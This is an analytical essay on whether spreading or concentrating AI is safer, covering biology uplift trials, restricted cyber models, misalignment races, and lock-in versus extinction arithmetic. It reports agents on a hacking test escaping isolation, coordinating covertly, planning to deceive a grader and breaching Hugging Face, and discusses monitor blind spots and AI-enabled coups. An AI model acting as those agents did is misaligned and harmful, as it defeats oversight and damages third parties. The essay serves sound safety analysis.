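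*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, working on tasks that modeled the steps for producing a virus but used a harmless one. Half could use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. The others could use only the internet.

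Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

This result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group. They calculate that, with the low rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further through almost every task. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.7, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.6. The trial makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely but doesn't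 rule out a moderate one.

The null result that Hong and colleagues reported is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same problems, so one cause of the null result has at least partly gone away. Better models might not help much if the participants had failed only because they lacked manual skill. Only another laboratory trial could show how many more novices would now succeed. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

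The trial also tested only novices. Someone with years of training starts much closer to a dangerous result, can recognize bad advice and knows what to ask next. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. OpenAI's recent tests also go beyond novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts the outcome of unpublished experiments, and another that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can carry out alone.

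SecureBio's independent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the newest of these models, OpenAI's flagship, as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no sudden jump. More troubling, an early version tested without the separate filters that OpenAI runs around the model rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all such requests, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, but an open release would remove the outer filters.

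### Early access for selected defenders

For software, the best evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. In April 2026 the company decided not to release it publicly. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before others had comparable models.

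The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious, and confirmed 91% as real and 62% as serious. Repair went more slowly, and open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The count came early in the customary 90 days for fixing a flaw, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches. But several maintainers told the company that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down.

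A slow repair rate changes Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. If defenders fix only a share *q* of the flaws they find before the attacker gets there, the number of usable flaws becomes *A* × (1 − *qD*/*N*). For a program with 100 flaws, the attacker's expected total is:

| Flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Fixes half | Fixes one in seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 38 | 46 |
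| 90 | 9 | 50 | 78 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 86 |

If defenders fix half or less of the flaws they find, the advantage never shifts to them. In May, about one in seven reported flaws had a patch. While repairs are this far behind, giving everyone a better tool for finding flaws mostly helps attackers, which is a reason to give defenders a head start.

The same update contains evidence for wider access. Anthropic had also released Claude Security, a tool that lets business customers scan their own code with a publicly available model. In three weeks they used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, much faster than flaws were repaired in open-source projects. Anthropic attributes the difference to the companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. Even so, the faster repairs came where the people responsible for the code could run the tool themselves.

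Not all security researchers accepted Anthropic's account. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, noted that few of the flaws had been patched, and objected to a company withholding the details while asking for trust. If Schneier is right about the model, holding it back achieved little, since attackers could already use models that were just as good. Mozilla's results suggest otherwise. While testing Mythos, it fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. His complaint about trust is harder to answer, because Anthropic decided who got the model and how much the public learned.

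Anthropic has since conceded much of the case for broad defensive access. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), the company added about 150 organizations to the project, predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and accepted that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced tools. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a compromise in which more customers would benefit from the successor model through products that return a patch or a security alert, but could not instruct the model directly. By October, Anthropic had three levels of access for security professionals it had vetted.

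Vetting is necessary because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers, and filters block both. This gives some support to Baker's story about the Hugging Face attack, in which only an open model was useful. A product that returns patches is close to what Howard feared, which was a narrow service for the public and full access for the owner. It may well protect more people than an open release would, but those people depend on Anthropic for that protection.

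### Goldwasser's case against slower research

Cryptography tests the argument further, because a single mathematical discovery could weaken systems worldwide. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an AI-assisted attack on some forms of lattice-based encryption, a leading method for protecting data against future quantum computers. American AI companies had also privately told the government about weaknesses in systems already in use. The National Security Agency urged a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems, and *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency also secretly tried to slow AI down.

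Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, joined the debate in December with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a discovery that threatens working systems, particularly when engineers need time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. She also thinks nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI companies.

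Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in more cryptography. Her argument still fits this field well, because defenders can replace a method they know is weak, and learning of the weakness early lets them start sooner. They also have time, since by her account the published attack would need quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions".

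Replacing encryption has a limit that ordinary patches don't, however, because new encryption can't protect a message that somebody has already copied. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) explains that attackers may store encrypted material today in the hope of reading it later. This makes early research more valuable to defenders and careless publication of a working attack more harmful.

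Goldwasser's position counts against leaving the research to a handful of companies, since the scrutiny she relies on comes from a large and independent community. It still allows temporary secrecy about the details of an attack, and it doesn't require anyone to publish a model's weights.

### Restricting a capability or a whole model

The offense-defense argument is a stronger case for restricting specific capabilities in specific domains than for restricting general-purpose models. In biology, a service that refuses detailed help with dangerous pathogens probably hinders defenders little, provided that vetted researchers can still get that help. In software, almost every defender needs the same skills as an attacker. A restriction there makes sense mainly to give defenders a head start, and the longer it lasts, the more defenders it leaves without the tool.

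A company that runs a model on its own servers can allow some uses and block others. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which gave the public a Mythos-class model but blocked security work that attackers could also use. The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce such limits, because users can remove the safeguards. If the same weights can help with both pathogens and software repair, a government can't withhold the first capability without withholding the second. Advocates who would block the release therefore have to weigh the biological danger they avert against the lost software defense and the extra power of whoever keeps the weights.

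## Misaligned AI and the limits of decentralization

Holding a model's weights gives someone power only if the model follows instructions. Some advocates fear that much more capable systems won't, and they think the concentration charge overlooks this risk. Spreading AI widely changes who gives the instructions, which matters little if a misaligned system disregards them.

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) just after Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI. The founders planned to share its work with everyone, and Altman expected that many AIs would stop "the occasional bad actors". An interviewer had asked whether sharing the work would empower Dr. Evil. Alexander replied that if Dr. Evil could control the first superintelligence, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because usable control by anybody was more than they had a right to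 expect.

Alexander conceded that openness makes sense if AI progresses slowly and is easy to control, because it prevents a sole owner from gathering too much power. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from unimpressive to superhuman too fast for anyone to test it. So far AI has improved over years, with several companies building similar models and open models following some months behind, but it has not proved easy to control. Advocates therefore need an argument that doesn't depend on a hard takeoff.

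### More developers, closer races

The argument starts from the premise that nobody has solved alignment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of cases in which agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions. The agents came from all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Cheating on a task is far less serious than a catastrophe, but the record suggests that no company has a reliable alignment method that the others lack.

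If nobody knows how to build advanced AI safely, adding developers leads to more unsafe attempts and puts each developer under more competitive pressure. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) distinguishes the control problem, which is how to design AI that does what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people who control it to serve the common good. He thinks openness makes a small group less likely to monopolize the benefits of AI, but also brings competitors closer together, which makes the control problem harder.

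Suppose a developer needs six months to build and test safety controls after the rest of its system works. With a two-year lead, it can finish them and still be first, but with a rival two months behind, it would lose first place by doing so. The same applies if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. If each rival has a 10% chance of skipping the safety work, the chance that at least one skips it is 27% with three rivals and 88% with 20. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applies this reasoning to OpenAI, arguing that however dangerous Google's DeepMind was on its own, a close competitor made it more dangerous.

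In Alexander's version, a careless developer downloads whatever a careful one publishes and switches it on while the careful one is still testing. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned how fast the takeoff would be and pointed to how much computing the first human-level AI would need. If only a few organizations can afford that much, a careless person with a download can't compete. This weakens the argument for restricting small developers, because most of the pressure to cut corners would then come from the leaders racing one another, and limits on the leaders would relieve it more directly.

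Advocates also worry that systems from different developers will fail in the same way. Bostrom points out that AIs built from one template might all contain the same control flaw, and that open development could make this more likely by letting laboratories share code instead of writing their own. He doesn't claim to know the net effect, since openness also brings in more developers, who might build more varied systems.

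### Disasters without a single culprit

In the scenarios above, one system goes badly wrong. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes "multipolar" failures, in which many powerful systems coexist and no single one causes the disaster. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he imagines software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it. The most automated firms trade with one another faster than people can follow and form a "production web" that needs no human workers. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business to countries with looser ones. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

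Critch tells several versions of the story, including one where engineers lose their jobs before managers and one where banks automate instead of being bypassed, and all of them end the same way. He concludes that aligning or shutting down one company's system may not be enough, because competition would push another company to take its place.

Misalignment still causes much of the harm in this story. If every company's software served its shareholders, it would presumably stop before it destroyed their drinking water. Critch's companies don't stop because their real objectives came out of training and nobody fully understands them. Competition explains why no company can risk pausing to find out what those objectives are.

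*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even without overtly hostile AI or a single dramatic advance. Governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and this dependence weakens as AI replaces both. Giving everyone a copy of a model wouldn't restore that dependence, because owning a copy wouldn't make anyone's work or cooperation more necessary. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A slow loss of control would also give people more chances to notice and respond than a hard takeoff would.

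Neither Critch nor Kulveit and colleagues propose a single developer as the remedy. Critch wants to reduce competitive pressure and have companies and AI systems deal with one another more cooperatively. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and ways to strengthen human influence.

### The case for many systems

Critics of centralization think a world with many AI systems is safer because the systems can check one another. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and led Meta's AI research, has argued that if someone builds a badly behaved AI, other people will use better ones to stop it. The economist Robin Hanson expects AI to advance through many small improvements that spread between developers, so that no one system pulls far ahead. He would have laws and contracts govern AIs, as they govern competing people and firms. Eric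 Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes building advanced AI as a collection of specialized services instead of one all-purpose agent, so that people could use some systems to criticize the plans of others.

Supporters of decentralization don't have to assume that any particular AI system is aligned, because rivals may be able to contain one that isn't. Similarly, a company doesn't need perfectly honest employees if its auditors are likely to catch the dishonest ones. A single worldwide project would have to get alignment right, because no rival could contain its mistakes.

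Openness also brings in people who have no stake in a project's success. Bostrom is skeptical of the mutual-checking argument but takes this one seriously. Developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get much clearer feedback on the latter. Outsiders may correct that optimism. They may also care more about safety than the developer does, since everyone benefits from safety but only the developer profits from performance. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that AI safety researchers themselves disagreed about openness, and accepted that many people were right to fear concentrated power.

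### When mutual checking works

AIs can restrain one another only if they are roughly equal in strength. A gap of a few months between the best model and its rivals may be harmless when models improve slowly, but if AI begins to speed up its own development, the same gap could make one system too strong for the others to restrain.

Their failures also have to be reasonably independent. Suppose three AI monitors each miss a dangerous action 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. But if half of each monitor's mistakes come from a blind spot that all three share, all three miss about 5% of dangerous actions, 50 times as many, and adding a hundred more monitors with the same blind spot would hardly help. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that an operator may not be able to tell such a failure from success, because the monitors all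 agree with high confidence.

The systems must also not collude. Drexler thinks people can make collusion difficult by using systems with different training and goals and limiting communication between them. Even without collusion, a balance among AIs may do nothing to help people. Bostrom observes that competition among modern humans did little to help the other human species that lived alongside them. He thinks AIs might compete for customers much as companies do, but asks whether any state would be strong enough to enforce the law among them.

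Finally, defense has to keep pace with attack, which makes mutual checking more promising in software than in biology.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they got around its controls.

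The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. On July 8 an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders in a shared store of software packages and that other agents could read their names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

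Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper about the test and expected a grader to reject flags obtained this way, so hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive it. Some found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. On July 11 they broke into the company's servers, mainly to learn how the grader worked. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted the ones they had calculated.

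The agents did very little to restrain one another. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them soon joined the attack, though many had written in their reasoning that it was out of scope. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. One agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes others that refused to take part, and describes an agent that paused over an unauthorized step, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

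This is evidence against the idea that having many AI agents is enough for safety. But about 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They had similar training and the same kind of task, and nobody had assigned them to guard anything. The incident is much weaker evidence about what would happen if different companies' models monitored one another for different owners.

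The discovery of the attack is the part of the story that best fits the critics' view. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what was happening. Hugging Face detected the break-in through its monitoring, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise. It cut off the agents' access on July 13 and announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI's security alarm went off only on July 19, and the company linked its agents to the attack the next day. OpenAI had tools that monitor models' reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach.

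So an independent company with its own AI and its own reasons to look caught what the developer had missed. But Baker's claim that only an open model could deal with the attack goes somewhat too far. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had detected the intrusion before it tried to analyze the attackers' actions with commercial models. When those models' safety filters blocked the work, it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The company also wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

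Luck may also have helped. A large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and METR couldn't determine why. The attack was already winding down when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

METR's account is also vulnerable to shared blind spots. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the investigation's scope and could remove confidential details, though METR reported that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

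On balance, the incident supports both advocates who say a leading company can lose control of its systems and critics who don't want that company to be the only one monitoring them. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. Others took it as a reason to slow the whole industry.

### Why a single developer may not be safer

Even if decentralization can't solve misalignment, centralization isn't necessarily safer. Which is safer depends on how much more careful a lone developer would be, and on how often rivals could contain one another's failures.

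Suppose a lone developer has a 5% chance of building a system that escapes control, with nobody else able to contain it, while five developers in a race have a 10% chance each. Without containment, the chance of at least one disaster among the five is 41%. If the others contain 80% of failures, it falls to about 10%, and if they contain 95%, to about 2.5%, which is half the lone developer's risk. These numbers are illustrative, but the two sides could likewise agree on how hard alignment is and still disagree about centralization if they expect different rates of containment. The calculation also treats the five failures as independent, whereas a flaw shared by all five systems would leave nobody to contain it.

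The lone developer's 5% is an assumption too. Bostrom argues that a large lead would give a developer the chance to pause, but the lead wouldn't give it a reason to. OpenAI was among the world's leading developers and had effective monitors, yet left them off. If a developer without rivals or outside critics were as error-prone as each of the five, the five would be safer as long as they contained about 80% of failures.

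Some benefits of openness don't require publishing weights. Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is probably good, whereas openness about code and technical insights could make the race to develop AI more competitive. He also sees an important benefit in letting outside researchers work with the most advanced systems, which a developer could do without giving the systems away.

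Advocates who use the misalignment reply to justify keeping AI in few hands also face Howard's objection. Alexander thought a government would break up any company that became too powerful, and that even a world ruled by Google would be a much smaller disaster than extinction. But that comparison supports having a single developer only if that developer is more likely to keep its AI under control. If the developer succeeds, whoever runs the company has a superhuman system that reliably obeys them.

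## Extinction, permanent tyranny and what can be undone

Alexander compared the scale of extinction and tyranny, but advocates can also compare how permanent they are. Extinction leaves nobody to correct the mistake, whereas people have overthrown, outlived or reformed many governments that held far too much power. If that pattern continues, a policy that reduces the risk of extinction may be worth having even if it somewhat raises the risk of tyranny, because a later generation could still remove the tyrant.

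The idea that permanent losses deserve special weight comes largely from Bostrom. He argued in 2003 that anyone who wants the greatest total wellbeing across all future generations should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb to maximize the probability of an OK outcome. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which criticizes the rule, explains that an outcome is OK if it avoids existential catastrophe. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes existential catastrophes as those "from which we could never come back".

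Bostrom's definition covers both extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Ord lists extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization, and "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives but is stuck in a terrible form. He put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at one in ten, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). His total for the next century, about one in six, includes the risk of unrecoverable dystopia.

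Under maxipok, Nick Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a permanent tyranny counts as the same kind of event as extinction, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The argument that extinction is worse because it is permanent works only if tyranny is usually temporary.

### Why past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined this premise in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived, and in a preview of the chapter for Econlib (2005) he asked whether this was "inherent or accidental". He answered that they faced some real difficulties but could have lasted much longer.

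Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies after 12 years. Caplan thinks Hitler would probably have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy, since he faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their successors then relaxed the system: Khrushchev released most of the slave laborers, Deng Xiaoping moved China toward a market economy, and Gorbachev's reforms escaped his control and ended the Soviet Union. Caplan thinks the regimes changed because new leaders no longer wanted to accept the sacrifices the system required. He rejects the popular explanation that communism had become unworkable, because the regimes were most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people and changed when conditions were comparatively good.

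The new leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has, but then it can't borrow ideas and falls behind its neighbors, until one of them is strong enough to remove it. A world government would face neither problem, because it would have no successful neighbor for its officials to envy and no rival to overtake it.

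This history supports the advocates less than they might hope. The corrections came from changes of leadership and the example of freer countries, and hardly at all from the regimes' victims. Caplan also observes that ordinary, less extreme authoritarian rule has been quite durable and is arguably still the most common form of government. Concentrated power has often been temporary in its worst form, but the milder forms that AI regulation seems likelier to produce have ended much less reliably.

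Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses, but they reflect how much his worry depends on political unification. He warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for unification, but he also accepts that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil.

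### How AI could make power permanent

Caplan thought new technology could stabilize a regime by solving the problem of succession, for instance by screening out secret doubters or keeping the leader alive. He expected better surveillance to do less, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was already enough to keep a country afraid. He hardly considered AI. When Bostrom suggested that a country might use an AI breakthrough to subjugate the world, Caplan replied that no country could keep a monopoly on it for long enough.

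In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make lock-in feasible, meaning that rulers could entrench a political or social order so deeply that nobody could undo it. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. An institution could keep its founders' values in an AI system that understands them in detail, store copies in many places, and correct errors so reliably that the values would survive for millions of years. To stop its working systems from drifting away from those values, it could start a fresh copy of the original whenever it faced an important decision.

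Such an institution would avoid most of the usual causes of collapse:

- *Succession.* AI systems don't age, so there need be no new generation of leaders with ideas of their own.
- *Defection.* Coups usually need soldiers or officials who join in or stand aside. AI systems that are loyal to the institution would do neither.
- *Revolt.* A government with enough loyal machines could watch and outfight everybody else.
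- *Foreign pressure.* This would disappear if one institution dominated the world.

The evidence on succession is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer without aging. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging, so a longer life wouldn't help them much unless AI also dealt with defectors and rebels.

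Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, but say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They assume it already dominates the world or has the backing of most major powers. They consider the arguments about storing values and defeating rivals solid, and the one about keeping AI systems loyal somewhat less certain. *Weak point in “most important century”*, an earlier post on the Cold Takes blog, called its own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy", although the blog had relied on the idea. Finnveden and colleagues also point out that some lock-in could be good, such as a lasting ban on weapons of mass destruction or a guarantee of basic rights.

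Permanent rule by a person also requires aligned AI. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more they should therefore worry about extinction and the less about permanent rule. The two sides of the dispute over concentration of power may often disagree about alignment without noticing.

### The break-even point

Suppose extinction destroys all of the future's value, and lock-in destroys a fraction *d* of it. A policy that lowers the risk of extinction by *a* percentage points and raises the risk of lock-in by *b* points is then worth having only if *a* is greater than *b* × *d*.

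If *a* is 2 and *b* is 5, the policy breaks even when *d* is 0.4. Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about the policy. One who thinks a locked-in world would lose a fifth of the future's value should support it, since they would expect a net gain of 1 point, while one who thinks it would lose nine tenths should oppose it, since they would expect a net loss of 2.5 points.

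Maxipok handles this badly because it treats every outcome as either OK or catastrophic, in effect rounding *d* to 0 or 1. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of governments that can end a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, which would permanently lower the value of civilization by 5% through less diversity and more authoritarian control. A 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe, so maxipok favors the world government. In the formula, *a* is 1, *b* is 100 because the lock-in is certain, and *d* is 0.05, so the policy gains 1 point and loses 5.

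Bostrom's defense is that likely futures may be either very good or very bad, with little in between, partly because any sufficiently good civilization might keep improving until it was close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of a permanent dictator, whose world could be anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good depending on what the dictator wanted. This seems right, so *d* has to be an average over many possible rulers.

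The advocates' hope that tyranny is reversible can go into the formula too. Suppose the policy adds 5 points to the chance of concentrated rule, but only some of that rule proves permanent:

| Share that proves permanent | Break-even *d* | Net gain if *d* = 0.2 | Net gain if *d* = 1 | Net gain if *d* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | +1 | −3 | −8 |
| 40% | 1 | +1.6 | 0 | −2 |
| 20% | 2 | +1.8 | +1 | 0 |
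| 10% | 4 | +1.9 | +1.5 | +1 |

If less than 40% of the added concentration proves permanent, the policy is worth having even for someone who thinks lock-in is just as bad as extinction. This is the best case for the argument from permanence, and it doesn't assume that tyranny can always be reversed.

But the table treats temporary tyranny as harmless, which is reasonable only for someone who cares almost entirely about the very long run. About a quarter of Cambodians died in three years under the Khmer Rouge. A temporary ruler can also use their time in power to make their rule permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a dictator who is secure for only ten years, uses them to gain another 20, and reaches AGI before those run out. The share of past tyrannies that ended may therefore be a poor guide to the share of future ones that would.

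Much also depends on how large *a* can be. If the risk of extinction from AI is 10%, cutting it by 2 points means removing a fifth of it, which is ambitious for a single policy. But David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. If he is right, removing a fifth of the risk would cut it by at least 10 points. With *b* at 5, the policy would then pass unless lock-in were more than twice as bad as extinction.

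The same goes for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban on building superintelligence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, accepts that such a ban needs strict monitoring and enforcement, including against countries that refuse to join. They still think it "wouldn't make much of a difference with regard to state power". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes this claim and calls it "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". Reason has a point, because an international force that can stop a government from building data centers is a considerable new power. But Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on their estimate of the danger and doesn't need *b* to be close to zero. If the ban cut the risk of extinction by 50 points and raised the risk of lock-in by 20, it would pass at any *d* below 2.5.

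Caplan's figures allow a rough check on *b* for a more modest treaty. If the treaty made a single world government 10 percentage points more likely, his estimates imply that the risk of lasting totalitarianism would rise by 2 to 2.5 points. If it also cut extinction risk by 2 points, it would break even at a *d* between 0.8 and 1. His estimates predate modern AI, so they may be too low for a world in which rulers have the tools that Finnveden and colleagues describe.

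### When survival is worse than extinction

*d* can be greater than 1, because a civilization in which suffering far outweighs everything good is worse than an extinct one. Caplan suggests that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". For someone who agrees, a policy that raises lock-in risk by as much as it lowers extinction risk does more harm than good. If *d* is 2, the policy with a *b* of 5 would have to cut extinction risk by more than 10 points to be worthwhile.

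A small chance of such an outcome can push the average *d* above the break-even point of 0.4. If nine out of ten possible lock-ins have a *d* of 0.3 and the tenth has a *d* of 3, the average is 0.57.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a person who took over the world could well do more harm than an AI system that did. People who seize power tend to be unusually ruthless, and some are sadistic or vengeful, while developers work hard to reward AI systems for being kind and honest. An AI able to take over would also be very competent and less prone to disastrous blunders. Davidson acknowledges reasons to doubt this. If an AI seized power, its training would have at least partly failed, and companies increasingly train models on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. A dictator with nothing left to fear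 might also become more decent.

The doubts look stronger after the attack on Hugging Face, in which few of OpenAI's agents held back. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several other people who had thought about the question had disagreed with Davidson, concluding that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

Davidson's argument also affects the other side of the formula. If a world run by misaligned AI would still have some value, preventing it is worth less than preventing extinction. For example, if AI takeover would destroy 80% of the future's value, a 2-point cut in that risk would be worth 1.6 points, and the break-even *d* would fall from 0.4 to 0.32.

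### Power seizure as a catastrophe of the same rank

Critics have long complained that worry about extinction distracts from the danger of people using AI to gain power. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay that Howard's group fast.ai published, argues that this danger is more likely, and that industry leaders who warn of rogue AI propose rules that would "further cement their power". A pseudonymous writer, dsj, accepts that misalignment is a real risk but thinks draconian controls on the resources needed for AI could help bring about permanent authoritarian rule.

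Some safety researchers now share much of this concern. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country. They focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. In a LessWrong post, *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson called the threat "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected".

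Even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. AI that obeys one person could replace them, and strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force. A company head could tell an AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass that loyalty to the next, and eventually the military would be using some of these systems. Or a few executives or officials could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover or hack the army's machines. They might not need to control many machines, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

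Davidson and colleagues consider the risk significantly higher if only one project is developing frontier AI. To spread some of the power, they recommend that developers share capabilities with several independent parties and that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier. Developers can share capabilities without publishing model weights, which nobody can take back once they are public. In the earlier illustrative calculation, going from five holders to ten would add only about half a percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe.

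Several of their other proposals lower both the risk of extinction and the risk of lock-in, so advocates can justify them without the argument from permanence. Audits that look for secret loyalties can also reveal misalignment, tighter security stops both thieves and scheming executives, and openness about what models can do helps outsiders watch for either danger.

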